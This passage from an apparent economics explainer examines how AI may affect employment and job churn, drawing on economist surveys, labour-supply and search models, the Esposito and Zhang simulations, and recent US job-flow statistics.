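Human bottlenecks, which Chandar calls weak links, offer better protection. If an order takes ten hours of work and AI learns to do nine of them almost instantly, a worker can complete ten orders in the time that one used to take. Chandar credits weak links and new tasks for the rise in pay since the industrial revolution, even as machines took over one task after another. But a bottleneck doesn't necessarily preserve the number of jobs. Customers would have to place ten times as many orders to keep everyone busy, and the protection disappears if AI learns to do the last hour as well. Chandar expects human input to remain fundamental,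 but he would be surprised if AI never learned to do most physical tasks.

### What economists expect from very capable AI

Karger and colleagues asked economists what would happen to the labour market if AI became extremely capable. Their survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of very accurate predictions. It described three scenarios for 2030:

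- Slow: AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all of the freelance software jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

The table shows the economists' average odds for each scenario and their median forecasts, in percent. *Labour force participation* is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025.

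| AI progress by 2030 | Odds | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Unemployment rate, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6 | 61.5 | 59.2 | 5 |
| Moderate | 47.4 | 60.7 | 57.0 | 6 |
| Rapid | 14.0 | 59.3 | 55.0 | 6 |
| Overall forecast | | 61.0 | 58.3 | 5 |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists' median forecasts for participation and unemployment together imply that about 52 percent of adults would have a job in 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with 56 percent in the slow one. That is a large loss, but far smaller than if AI took every new task. The economists expect care and service occupations to grow from 46 to 57 percent of the labour force in the rapid scenario, while the white-collar share stays at about 20 percent. They attributed their forecasts of only modest economic growth to slow adoption, industries where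 human labour is the bottleneck, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres.

Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid scenario. They take the 4.2-point gap between labour force participation rates of 59.2% and 55.0%, apply it to the 270 million people now aged 16 and over, and round the result down from about 11 million. These people are outside the labour force, so they don't count as unemployed. The calculation doesn't separate those who gave up looking for work from those who could afford to stop, although AI replacing workers was among the most common themes in the economists' written explanations.

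The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. When the researchers pooled the economists' individual forecasts, they found roughly a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45 percent in 2050 in the rapid scenario. Some people at AI companies expect much faster job losses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20 percent within five years, whereas the economists' median for 2030 is 6 percent even in the rapid scenario.

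Most of the disagreement is about economics rather than how good AI will get. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a figure of 5.2 percent for the share of variance due to differences over AI capabilities. Watching AI improve may therefore not settle the argument, though two economists reading the same scenario can picture rather different systems.

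The economists probably put the odds of the slow scenario too high, because by late 2026 AI had already reached much of what it describes for software, more than three years early. They would have more reason to keep their other forecasts, because the scenarios describe what AI can do and leave open how quickly firms adopt it.

### Working less by choice

Chandar forecasts a fall in employment because he thinks AI will eventually make people so much richer that they need their wages less, and fewer of them will choose to work. He does not expect work to become hard to find. His argument is about the supply of labour, whereas most arguments about AI and jobs are about demand.

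Higher pay has two opposite effects on that choice. The *income effect* is that a richer person can afford more free time. The *substitution effect* is that an hour off costs more in lost pay, which encourages people to work. Income that people receive whether or not they work, such as rent, dividends or a government payment, has only an income effect.

A textbook example shows how much this matters. Someone has T hours a week to divide between work and leisure. They earn a wage w for each of the h hours they work, and receive a further m a week regardless. If they choose h to maximise

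a × ln(wh + m) + (1 − a) × ln(T − h)

where a is the weight they put on consumption relative to leisure, the solution is

h = aT − (1 − a) × m/w

or zero if that is negative. With T = 100 and a = 0.4, they choose these hours:

| Hourly wage | Other weekly income | Hours worked per week |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $0 | 40 |
| $60 | $0 | 40 |
| $30 | $600 | 28 |
| $60 | $1,200 | 28 |
| $30 | $2,000 | 0 |

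For someone with no other income, the two effects of a pay rise cancel out, so they work the same hours. Doubling both wages and other income also leaves hours unchanged. In this example, people work less only if their other income grows faster than their wages. Chandar imagines a government that pays everyone $1 million a year. This person would then work only for more than about $290 an hour.

His precedent is the European aristocracy of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, who lived on rents from land. An extra hour of work would have earned them little, so they went to balls and played polo while the poor worked. Today higher earners work longer hours than other people, probably because their hourly pay is high.

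The main evidence against Chandar's forecast is that people have so far kept working as they have grown richer. By his own account, labor force participation among Americans of prime working age has been fairly flat for 25 years, after rising as women entered the workforce. Men's participation has drifted down but is still near 90 percent, and for decades around 90 percent of households with children have had at least one working adult. People have taken some of their gains as shorter hours. In Western countries they worked about 40 percent more hours in the mid-nineteenth century than they do now. If AI had the same effect, the working week might shrink from 38 hours to about 27 with no net job loss.

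Chandar replies that things will be different if much of the gain from AI arrives as capital income, which doesn't reward people for working. His argument depends on ordinary households receiving that income. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, up from 71 percent in 2023. They expect the median household's real income to reach $100,000, only about a quarter above its 2023 level. Few such households could afford to stop working. For Chandar to be right, the economy would probably have to grow much faster than this, or governments would have to redistribute far more of the gains.

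Economists do think public payments would affect whether people work. In the same survey, their median forecast was that a universal basic income of $1,000 a month would lower labor force participation by 2 percentage points in 2030, or about 5.5 million people. But payments could also encourage work. Chandar notes that many people would work 40 hours a week if the government paid $1 million a year only to those who did.

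He also gives several ways he could be wrong. For example, weak links might keep the economy from becoming rich enough, or many people might want work for its own sake. And with enough attractive new things to buy, people may go on wanting more money however much they have.

### Which jobs, and by when

The Journal's panel asked about net jobs, which Chandar took to mean the participation rate of people of prime working age. He considers hours or wages reasonable alternatives. Someone who expects everyone to stay employed but work shorter weeks would answer "no change" on his measure and "loss" on a measure of hours.

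A four-percentage-point fall in the employment-to-population ratio can be good or bad news, depending on the cause. If sudden shocks caused it, employers want fewer workers, wages in the affected occupations fall or stagnate, and many people without jobs would like one. If people stopped working because they were richer, employers compete for the remaining workers, wages rise, and most people outside the workforce are content to be there. Chandar thinks his million-dollar payment would greatly improve welfare even with fewer jobs. Wages are an imperfect guide to the cause because competition from AI could hold them down in either case, so it also matters whether people outside the workforce say they want a job.

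Chandar said the question put to the panel also had no clear time horizon, and he answered for about 50 years ahead. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios stop at 2030, and the July statement covers ten years. The horizon makes a large difference in the survey by Karger and colleagues, where the economists' overall forecast has participation falling by 1.6 percentage points between 2025 and 2030 but by 4.3 points by 2050. Much of that decline would happen without rapid AI progress, partly because the population is ageing. The Congressional Budget Office, by contrast, projects a participation rate of about 62.2 percent in 2050, close to today's.

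Forecasts of AI itself vary even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* reports a survey whose median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy the technology. The previous survey had put full automation at 2164, and both surveys predate the progress of 2026. Someone who accepts these dates could agree that AI will eventually do every new task and still forecast no change in employment for the next ten years.

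Chandar would hesitate to bet much money on his own forecast, because it assumes that everything except AI continues on its present course. He also worries that a slow, disruptive adjustment could make politics volatile enough to change the long-run outcome.

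## How churn can turn into lower employment

Even if AI creates as many jobs as it destroys, employment can settle at a lower level because people spend time out of work between jobs. Faster churn can leave more people between jobs at any moment, and anything that slows their search keeps them out of work longer.

Economists usually analyse this with two rates. Let s be the share of employed people who lose their job in a month, and f the share of unemployed people who find one. If u is the unemployment rate, then each month s(1 − u) of the labour force becomes unemployed and fu finds work. Unemployment stops changing once these two flows are equal, which gives

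u = s/(s + f)

With a job-loss rate of 1.5 percent and a job-finding rate of 28 percent, unemployment is about 5.1 percent. If AI raised the job-loss rate to 2 percent and changed nothing else, unemployment would be 6.7 percent. To bring it back to 5.1 percent, the job-finding rate would have to rise to about 37 percent, which would shorten the average search from 3.6 months to 2.7. The table shows these cases and two others for a labour force of 1,000 people.

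| Job-loss rate (%) | Job-finding rate (%) | Unemployment rate (%) | People losing work each month | People finding work each month | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 28 | 5.1 | 14 | 14 | 949 |
| 2 | 28 | 6.7 | 19 | 19 | 933 |
| 2 | 37 | 5.1 | 19 | 19 | 949 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 7.0 | 14 | 14 | 930 |
| 2 | 20 | 9.1 | 18 | 18 | 909 |

In every row, as many people find work as lose it each month, so the net employment change is zero. Employment is still 40 lower in the last row than in the first because losses exceed hires for a while during the transition. If the job-loss rate rises from 1.5 to 2 percent, almost 90 percent of the adjustment happens within six months. Someone who looked only at the flows a year later would see creation and destruction in balance and could easily miss the fall.

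The job-loss rate, s, covers only people who become unemployed. A bank clerk who goes straight to a job at a hospital adds to churn but not to s, so churn can rise without affecting unemployment. The formula also leaves out people who stop looking for work. Even if nobody stops looking, a rise in the unemployment rate from 5.1 to 6.7 percent lowers the employment-to-population ratio from 59.4 to 58.4 percent at the early-2025 participation rate.

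### Faster innovation and shorter-lived jobs

Aghion and Howitt (1994), in *Growth and Unemployment*, analysed how faster growth affects unemployment when workers have to change jobs before anyone can use a new technology. They found two effects, one that raises unemployment and one that lowers it.

Growth shortens the life of jobs. Suppose a new job produces output worth 100 and pays 70. Its equipment and methods never change, while wages in the economy rise with the newest technology. If the job's output falls behind that of the newest jobs by 3 percent a year, its output no longer covers the going wage after about 12 years. At 5 percent a year, the job lasts only about 7 years. Aghion and Howitt call this the *creative destruction effect*. It raises the job-loss rate. It also lowers the job-finding rate, because employers have fewer years to recover the cost of filling a vacancy and so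 open fewer vacancies.

But growth can also raise the value of opening a job, which they call the *capitalisation effect*. In the simple version that Kudoh (2025), in *Labor Economics B*, teaches, the value of a filled job is

(p − w)/(r − g + λ)

where p − w is the yearly profit on the job, r the interest rate, g the growth rate and λ the rate at which jobs end. With a profit of 10, an interest rate of 5 percent and a 10 percent chance each year that the job ends, the job is worth about 77 when growth is 2 percent and 91 when growth is 4 percent. Employers respond by opening more vacancies, and unemployed people find work sooner.

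The capitalisation effect assumes that a job's profits grow with the economy, which happens only if existing jobs can use the new technology. *Technological Progress, Job Creation and Job Destruction* (Mortensen and Pissarides, 1998) therefore lets employers update an existing job at a cost. Faster growth lowers unemployment when updating is cheap and raises it when the cost is above a critical level. A law firm that gives its paralegals an AI research tool is updating their jobs, whereas one that closes its research department and buys the service from a new AI-based supplier is destroying jobs. In some extensions of the model in an earlier version, *Technological progress* (Mortensen and Pissarides, 1995), faster growth increases gross job reallocation with no clear-cut effect on total employment, which is very close to churn without net loss.

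So theory alone doesn't determine the sign of the effect. Hornstein, Krusell and Violante (2005), in *The Replacement Problem in Frictional Economies*, fitted a model to US data, both with and without the option for employers to upgrade existing jobs. In the model, faster improvement in equipment raised unemployment in both cases, and only a little less when employers could upgrade. This is because US employers fill a vacancy in about four weeks while a machine lasts more than 11 years, so starting again with a new worker costs little more than upgrading the old job. The ability to upgrade would matter more in a country where hiring is slow, or if displaced workers lost skills, which the model's identical workers do not.

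Evidence on past technology is mixed too. In *Technology Shocks and Job Flows*, Michelacci and López-Salido separated improvements that raise productivity generally from improvements in new equipment. After general improvements, churn increased, with both job creation and job destruction rising, and total employment fell. After improvements in equipment, job destruction fell and employment rose. This second finding is hard to reconcile with the result of Hornstein and colleagues, whose model is about equipment. AI probably belongs partly in each category, since it needs a lot of new hardware but also changes how people work with existing equipment.

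### When a layoff destroys skills

Economists also use *turbulence* in a narrower technical sense, which comes from Ljungqvist and Sargent's *The European Unemployment Dilemma* (1997). They wanted to explain why unemployment in the European members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose from an average of 4.7 percent in 1974–79 to 9.2 percent in the 1980s, while the US rate rose only from 6.7 to 7.2 percent. They define turbulence as the risk that workers lose skills when they are laid off, so a more turbulent economy need not have more layoffs. In all their main simulations, the chance of being laid off stays the same, while the risk of losing skills in a layoff changes.

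In their model, a worker's pay is a wage multiplied by a skill level between 1 and 2. It takes almost eight years of continuous work to get from the bottom level to the top, and skills decline during unemployment. A laid-off worker receives about 70 percent of their previous pay for as long as they are unemployed, and loses the benefit only by turning down a job that pays at least that much.

In the model, a worker with a skill level of 2 and a wage of 0.9 per unit of skill is paid 1.8. After a layoff, the worker receives a benefit of about 1.26. If the worker kept their skills, another job at the same wage would pay 1.8 again, and they would take it. If the layoff cut their skill level to 1.2, perhaps because their expertise was in something machines now do, the same wage would pay 1.08, and even the highest wage in the model, 1, would pay only 1.2. Every available job would then pay less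 than the benefit, and the worker could refuse any of them without losing it. The worker might still take a job to rebuild their skills, but would have little reason to hurry. In the simulations, someone who has fallen from the top skill level to the bottom puts only 6 percent of the maximum effort into finding work.

The table gives results for four degrees of skill loss, in percent. Long-term unemployment means a year or more.

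| Skill loss at layoff | Unemployment rate with benefits | Unemployment rate without benefits | Long-term share of the unemployed with benefits | Long-term share of the unemployed without benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.95 | 6.28 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Low | 7.13 | 5.81 | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 8.84 | 5.77 | 23.5 | 0.6 |
| High | 14.87 | 5.73 | 55.6 | 0.6 |

In Ljungqvist and Sargent's model, generous benefits greatly reduce employment when skills lose their value, but do little harm otherwise. When they raised the skill loss further, the model had no stable solution, because the taxes needed to pay for benefits and the number of people claiming them kept pushing each other up.

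Without benefits, unemployment falls slightly as skill losses grow, because people accept lower-paid work. Even so, a new worker's expected lifetime consumption, after allowing for the effort of work and search, is 8 percent lower with high skill loss than with none. With benefits, it is almost 16 percent lower. In a country with low benefits, AI could therefore wipe out the value of many people's experience and reduce their pay without lowering employment.

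Ljungqvist and Sargent also simulated a single two-week shock in which the layoff rate rises twentyfold and everyone who becomes unemployed loses all the skills they had built up. Unemployment jumps by about 16 percentage points with or without unemployment benefits. It falls quickly without benefits, but with them, nearly half of the unemployed have at some point been out of work for a year or more.

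In 1994, a single person unemployed for more than a year received benefits, including housing benefits, worth about 9 percent of previous net pay in the United States, 54 to 63 percent in Spain, France and Germany, and 78 percent in the Netherlands. The mechanism should therefore be weak in the United States under its ordinary rules. The model assumes that workers are not averse to risk, which leaves out the main reason for unemployment insurance. It can show how benefits affect unemployment after a shock to skills, but not whether a country would be better off without them.

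The main challenge came from a remark by Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, who suggested in 1998 that workers were accepting smaller pay rises in exchange for job security because they feared their skills would lose value. Den Haan, Haefke and Ramey built this into a model in which people who leave a job voluntarily also risk losing skills. In the model, even a very small risk made workers more reluctant to leave their jobs, so fewer jobs ended and turbulence lowered unemployment.

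Baley, Ljungqvist and Sargent (2023) defended the original theory, which two of them had written, in *Cross-phenomenon restrictions*. In the model of den Haan and colleagues, jobs differ so little in productivity that workers gain almost nothing by moving, so a tiny risk of losing skills is enough to deter them. If this were realistic, heavy layoff costs would nearly stop voluntary moves, yet workers change jobs on a large scale in countries with very different layoff costs. When the gains from moving are large enough to fit that evidence, the original result reverses only if people who quit face about half the risk of skill loss that laid-off workers face. In den Haan and colleagues' version, 5 percent of that risk is enough.

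Given this reply, turbulence probably raises unemployment where benefits are generous. But workers' fear of moving is probably real even if it isn't the dominant effect, and it matters for interpreting the statistics on AI. If AI makes office workers expect their experience to be worth less elsewhere, they will quit less, and churn can fall.

### When work moves between industries

People may also take longer to find work when the new jobs are in a different industry. In 1982 the economist David Lilien argued that shifts of demand between industries caused at least half of the fluctuations in US unemployment since the Second World War. His evidence was that unemployment was high in years when employment growth differed a lot between industries. He measured this *dispersion* as the standard deviation of industries' employment growth rates, weighted by industry size. If Lilien were right, an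 AI boom that moved work from banking to construction could raise unemployment a good deal, even if total demand for labour did not fall.

Abraham and Katz (1986), in *Cyclical Unemployment*, showed that an ordinary recession produces the same pattern. Suppose the economy has two sectors of equal size, services and manufacturing, where employment normally grows by 3 percent and 1 percent a year. When total output grows one percentage point slower than usual, employment growth falls by half a point in services and one and a half points in manufacturing.

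| Year | Output growth relative to trend (points) | Services employment (%) | Manufacturing employment (%) | Dispersion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | +3 | +1 | 1 |
| Recession | −2 | +2 | −2 | 2 |
| Boom | +2 | +4 | +4 | 0 |

Dispersion doubles in the recession, just as unemployment rises, even though the slump is the only reason demand has shifted between the two sectors. Abraham and Katz found that the US economy met the conditions for this. Across 11 major sectors between 1949 and 1980, those with slower trend growth tended to be more sensitive to the business cycle, with a correlation of about −0.5.

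They used vacancies to tell the two explanations apart. If unemployment rises because work is moving between industries, vacancies should rise too, because the growing industries have jobs they cannot fill. If it rises because total demand is weak, vacancies should fall. Using an index of help-wanted advertising as a proxy for vacancies, they found that vacancies fell when dispersion rose, which points to weak demand.

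The same test is useful for AI. If unemployment and vacancies rose together, that would suggest that AI is moving work faster than people can follow. If unemployment rose while vacancies fell, that would mean employers want fewer workers overall, but the test couldn't show whether the cause was a recession or net job loss from AI.

Later work has kept a smaller role for Lilien's idea. In *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment Reconsidered*, Brainard and Cutler measured shifts with differences in stock-market returns between industries instead of employment figures, which recessions distort. They attribute about 40 percent of postwar US unemployment to reallocation on average, but find that the business cycle better explains much of the change in unemployment over time. *A Multisector Equilibrium Search Model of Labor* (2016) also reached a conclusion contrary to Lilien's for the recession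 that began in 2008, using a model of construction and the rest of the economy in which changing sector is costly.

*Secular Labor Reallocation and Business Cycles* (Chodorow-Reich and Wieland, 2017) may be the most relevant test for AI. It compares local areas in the United States between 1980 and 2014, and estimates how much reallocation between industries each area faced from its initial mix of industries and national trends in those industries. Reallocation raised local unemployment during national recessions but made little difference during expansions. The paper's model reproduces this by assuming that workers can't move freely between industries and that employers rarely cut pay in cash terms. A likely reason is that relative pay can adjust in an expansion through raises in the growing industries, whereas in a recession some pay would have to fall. In the model, reallocation also makes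 national unemployment considerably worse in recessions but hardly affects total employment in expansions.

If that carries over to AI, displacing the same number of workers could reduce employment a little in a good year and a lot in a bad one. It would also make forecasters on both sides harder to prove wrong, because AI's effect might stay invisible for years and then appear all at once in a downturn that began for another reason.

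### Jobs lost now, jobs created later

Caballero and Hammour argue in *On the Timing and Efficiency of Creative Destruction* that an efficient economy would concentrate both job creation and job destruction in recessions, when moving people between jobs loses the least output. They add that creation can lag behind destruction when workers and investors can't write complete contracts with each other. For example, a company that pays for equipment and training up front may worry that staff will later use their position to demand a larger share of the return, and so create fewer jobs than would be worthwhile.

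Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, give a simpler reason why AI's job losses might come first. AI can save labour on existing products at once, while new products take time to create jobs. An established software company already has customers and a queue of support tickets, so it can use AI to answer the tickets as soon as the tool works well enough. An entrepreneur who uses AI to write a new program still has to test it, find customers and arrange distribution before hiring many people.

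In the model, making one unit of a product involves many tasks, each of which takes a person an hour. With AI, a task takes some computing plus 0.2 hours for a person to review and correct the result. The firm chooses whichever method is cheaper. AI does a fifth of the tasks at the start, so the average task takes 0.84 hours of work instead of 1. If cheaper computing raised AI's share to a quarter, the average would fall to 0.80 hours, almost 5 percent less labour for the same output.

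New products begin as projects. Founders do most of the development in their own unpaid time and hire some help. A project takes about 4.8 years on average to become a product or be abandoned. Esposito and Zhang count founders' time separately and report effects on *hired hours*, the hours that employers pay for.

They then simulate an AI improvement that raises the efficiency of computing by 50 percent and cuts the founder effort needed to start a project by 25 percent. When existing products become cheaper to make, their output rises gradually, closing roughly a fifth of the gap to its new most profitable level each year.

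If the efficiency gain arrives suddenly, hired hours fall by 4.6 percent at once, recover after about three years, and are 0.3 percent above the starting level after 15. If the same gain spreads over seven years, which is close to how AI use has spread so far, hired hours fall by at most 0.23 percent, in the fourth year, and recover by the seventh. The table shows how much the result depends on the speed of the gain and on how quickly existing products increase their output.

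| Efficiency gain arrives over | Largest fall in hired hours, output adjusts gradually (%) | Years to recover | Largest fall, output of existing products never adjusts (%) | Years to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time (sudden) | 4.6 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 11.1 |
| 2 years | 1.1 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 11.1 |
| 5 years | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.9 | 11.1 |
| 7 years | 0.2 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 11.2 |
| 10 years | 0.1 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 11.1 |

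In Esposito and Zhang's simulation, almost all of the 4.6 percent fall in hired hours depends on the assumption that existing products gain buyers slowly. When they let existing products expand their output immediately, a sudden gain reduced hired hours by only 0.07 percent, even though new products took as long as before to arrive. As before, the result depends on price elasticity, but here demand takes time to respond to price. Nobody has measured that delay for AI, and Esposito and Zhang chose the rate of a fifth a year instead of estimating it.

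The model also has no unemployment, because wages adjust until everyone who wants to work at the going rate can do so. In the sudden case, real wages fall by 9.2 percent at first, and people respond by working less. In practice, employers rarely cut pay that fast and would probably cut more jobs instead. The model doesn't distinguish fewer workers from shorter hours either, so a 4.6 percent fall in hours could mean that 4.6 percent of employees lose their jobs, or that everyone goes from a 38-hour week to just over 36 hours.

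### Why the long-run sign depends on income

Whether hired hours end up higher or lower depends on the income effect, which is also behind Chandar's forecast of lower employment. In Esposito and Zhang's model, the relationship is

change in hours ≈ φ × (change in real wage − σ × change in consumption)

with all changes in percent. The number φ measures how strongly people respond to pay and is 0.5 in the main case. The number σ measures the income effect. After 15 years, with a sudden gain and gradual adjustment of output, the results are as follows.

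| Income effect (σ) | Real wage (%) | Consumption (%) | Hired hours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | +4.8 | +9.0 | +2.4 |
| Partial (0.6) | +4.6 | +6.6 | +0.3 |
| Strong (1) | +4.4 | +5.5 | −0.5 |

The technology is the same in all three rows, and people are better off in each. In the middle row, the formula gives 0.5 × (4.6 − 0.6 × 6.6), or about 0.3. With a strong income effect, hired hours had still not recovered after 25 years, but that would mean people had taken part of their gains as free time.

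Esposito and Zhang chose 0.6 based on studies of lottery winners. For each extra dollar of unearned income, winners earned about 10 cents less in Sweden and about 50 cents less in the United States. These estimates vary widely, and the model's long-run result changes sign within the range of values Esposito and Zhang tried. At 0.75, in the version where output adjusts immediately, hired hours were already slightly below their starting level after 15 years.

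The gain in the main case also comes almost entirely from new products. In the version where output adjusts immediately, hired hours are 0.03 percent lower after 15 years if computing becomes more efficient but projects don't become easier to start. If projects become easier to start without the efficiency gain, hours are 0.30 percent higher. The 25 percent cut in founders' effort is an assumption, so the model shows how new products could restore hours but is weak evidence that they will.

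Two other assumptions make a mild result more likely. The model assumes that every task AI does needs 0.2 hours of human review, however good AI becomes, which rules out AI doing new tasks without people. It also assumes that efficiency rises 50 percent over seven years. That is slow compared with recent AI progress, although the cost of getting acceptable work done throughout an economy changes more slowly than the abilities of the best systems. In the version with immediate adjustment, doubling efficiency and halving founders' effort raised hours by about 0.5 percent after 15 years, so a larger improvement does not by itself make the long-run result worse.

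The 0.23 percent dip in the model is too small to see in payroll data, so the lack of an effect on industry job flows up to early 2026 fits both slow diffusion and no effect at all. A sudden gain of the simulated size would have been visible.

### The net reinstatement ratio and work that statistics record late

To track whether new work is keeping up, Esposito and Zhang propose a *net reinstatement ratio*:

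R = paid hours in additional activities / paid hours of work displaced by automation

Paid hours removed by AI and paid hours in new activities are counted from the same base year. If AI has removed 100 million paid hours since then and new activities employ people for 60 million, the ratio is 0.6. A ratio above 1 means new activities use more paid hours than automation has removed. Time that founders spend on their own projects doesn't count until someone pays for it.

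The ratio's denominator is hard to measure because it requires an estimate of the work people would have done without automation. Esposito and Zhang calculated a rough historical version for the United States, using Autor and colleagues' data on new job titles. They divided employment in titles added between 1990 and 2018 by the employment lost in shrinking occupations, which gave a ratio of 2.92. When they also counted occupations that had grown more slowly than total employment as having lost jobs, the ratio fell to 1.09. New work therefore either far exceeded losses or barely kept up with them, depending on how losses are counted. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that neither figure isolates the effect of automation.

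The ratio also leaves out growth in existing activities, such as the extra sales of a service that AI makes cheaper. In the model, this growth does a lot to restore hours after a sudden improvement. A ratio below 1 would therefore not prove a net job loss, so it would need to appear next to the change in total hours.

Official statistics quickly record the jobs that established employers cut, but they can be slower to record new work, which may begin as a founder's unpaid time, a contractor's project or a job on an online platform. Suppose new activities employ people for 90 million hours and 100 million hours are displaced, but a third of the new hours have not yet been recorded. The measured ratio of new to displaced hours is then 0.6, although the true ratio is 0.9.

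Esposito and Zhang added such a delay to their simulations. In the case where the gain spreads over seven years, the results were:

| Average delay in recording new work | Largest recorded fall in hired hours (%) | Recorded recovery (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 6.9 |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 7.7 |
| 2 years | 0.84 | 9.3 |
| 3 years | 0.99 | 11.7 |

When records are late by an average of three years, the recorded fall is more than four times the real one and appears to last almost five years longer. With a sudden improvement, the recorded low point hardly changes, at 4.75 instead of 4.58 percent, but the recovery seems to take 14 years instead of three. The delay doesn't change the true path in either case.

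Some evidence suggests that US payroll data miss a lot of work. The number of US businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, or 5.1 percent, while private payrolls grew by a net 0.89 million jobs. Esposito and Zhang estimate that the new businesses' receipts equal the pay of about 1.3 million payroll jobs. That probably overstates the number of jobs, because receipts also cover expenses, new businesses are likely to be smaller than average, and most businesses without employees are part-time. The number of such businesses was already growing by 2.7 percent a year, so only about half of the 2024 increase is unusual. Nothing in the figures links the increase to AI.

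Payroll data also miss some losses, such as the fall in freelance translation work. The simulations record all losses immediately, so late recording appears to bias results only towards pessimism.

Esposito and Zhang both work at micro1, which has a commercial interest in this question because it earns its money from the kind of AI-related work that the paper predicts will grow. The company finds and manages human contractors who label data and train models for AI companies. According to its *newsroom* page, it also sells an AI recruiter that finds and vets job candidates. It raised $35 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $500 million (Gülen, 2025, *AI data startup Micro1 raises $35 million at a $500 million valuation*). The paper names human data work for AI training as an example of new work that payroll statistics miss, though it describes the amount as small next to total payroll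 employment.

This interest is a reason to check the assumptions, but it doesn't make the calculations wrong. Some findings are unwelcome for a company in that position, including the immediate 4.6 percent fall and the lower hours under a strong income effect. The assumptions that lead towards recovery, especially the cheaper start for new projects and the prompt recording of every loss, deserve the most scrutiny because they have the least evidence.

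## Whether AI has raised labour market churn so far

If AI were already creating and destroying jobs on a large scale, gross job flows should have grown and the mix of occupations should be shifting faster than before. The United States has good data on both, and neither shows a break that coincides with the spread of AI, although some of the tests could miss a fairly large effect.

### Job flows, hiring and layoffs

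Private employers created and destroyed almost the same number of jobs in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job gains 7.4 million, losses 7.3 million, during first quarter 2026*. The table compares that quarter with the three before it, in millions of jobs. Excess reallocation, the churn beyond that needed for the net change, is twice the smaller of job gains and job losses.

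| Quarter | Jobs created | Jobs destroyed | Net change | Excess reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | 7.6 | 7.9 | −0.3 | 15.2 |
| Third, 2025 | 7.5 | 7.6 | −0.1 | 15.0 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 7.8 | 7.2 | +0.6 | 14.5 |
| First, 2026 | 7.4 | 7.3 | +0.1 | 14.6 |

The second-quarter figures come from Right Now Oregon's *Nationwide private sector job losses exceed gains in second quarter 2025* (2026), the third-quarter figures from a Bureau of Labor Statistics release, and the fourth-quarter figures from the bureau's *Economics Daily*. The bureau planned to revise five years of data with the first-quarter release, so small differences between the last row and the others mean little.

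By this measure, churn was slightly lower in early 2026 than in mid-2025, and low by historical standards. Job losses equalled 6.0 percent of private employment in the second quarter of 2025 and about 5.5 percent in early 2026. Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger put the quarterly average at nearly 8 percent in 2006. AI may still have added to churn, because the rate of job loss had been falling for decades and might have fallen further without AI.

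A moderate AI effect would be hard to see in these numbers. If AI destroyed a million jobs a year and created a million others, quarterly job losses and gains would each rise by 250,000, or about 3 percent. By comparison, losses rose by 668,000 between the first and second quarters of 2025.

Worker flows have changed only a little. The next table uses the JOLTS survey of employers to compare October 2026 with October 2025, in millions of people.

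| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hires | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| All separations | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Quits | 2.9 | about 3.3 |
| Layoffs and discharges | 1.9 | about 1.6 |

The 2025 column gives the first estimates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025). The 2026 figures for hires and separations come from Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). The other two 2026 figures are calculated from the rates in Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026), which are 3.4 percent of jobs for hires, 2.1 percent for quits and 1 percent for layoffs.

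If AI were pushing large numbers of people out of work, layoffs should be rising, but Irwin puts them near historic lows. He also reports that openings rose between September and October by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, although both fields look vulnerable to AI. One month's openings are noisy, and the bureau called the national total little changed. On Abraham and Katz's test, unemployment and vacancies would rise together if work were moving between industries faster than people could follow. The openings rate has climbed from 4.0 percent in December 2025 to 4.6 percent, but unemployment, at 4.1 percent in October, has not risen with it.

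The November jobs report was weaker, with payrolls shrinking by 6,000 when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent mainly because people left the labour force, which has lost 1 million people in a year. Carl Weinberg, an economist at High Frequency Economics, blames the weak payroll growth on a shortage of workers and thinks demand for labour is still strong.

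Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) gives an employment-to-population ratio of 59.3 percent and a participation rate of 61.8 percent. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected participation to fall from 62.6 percent in early 2025 to 61.0 percent by 2030, so about half of that fall has already happened. An ageing population and lower immigration could explain much of the decline so far, and these figures provide no evidence that AI contributed to it.

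### Occupational churn since 1880

Job flows can stay level while the kinds of work people do change. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, therefore measured the mix of occupations directly, using census records from 1880 onwards and later household surveys. They sorted jobs into 20 broad groups, worked out each group's share of employment at the start and end of a decade, and added up the changes without regard to sign:

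churn = Σ |sᵢ(end) − sᵢ(start)|

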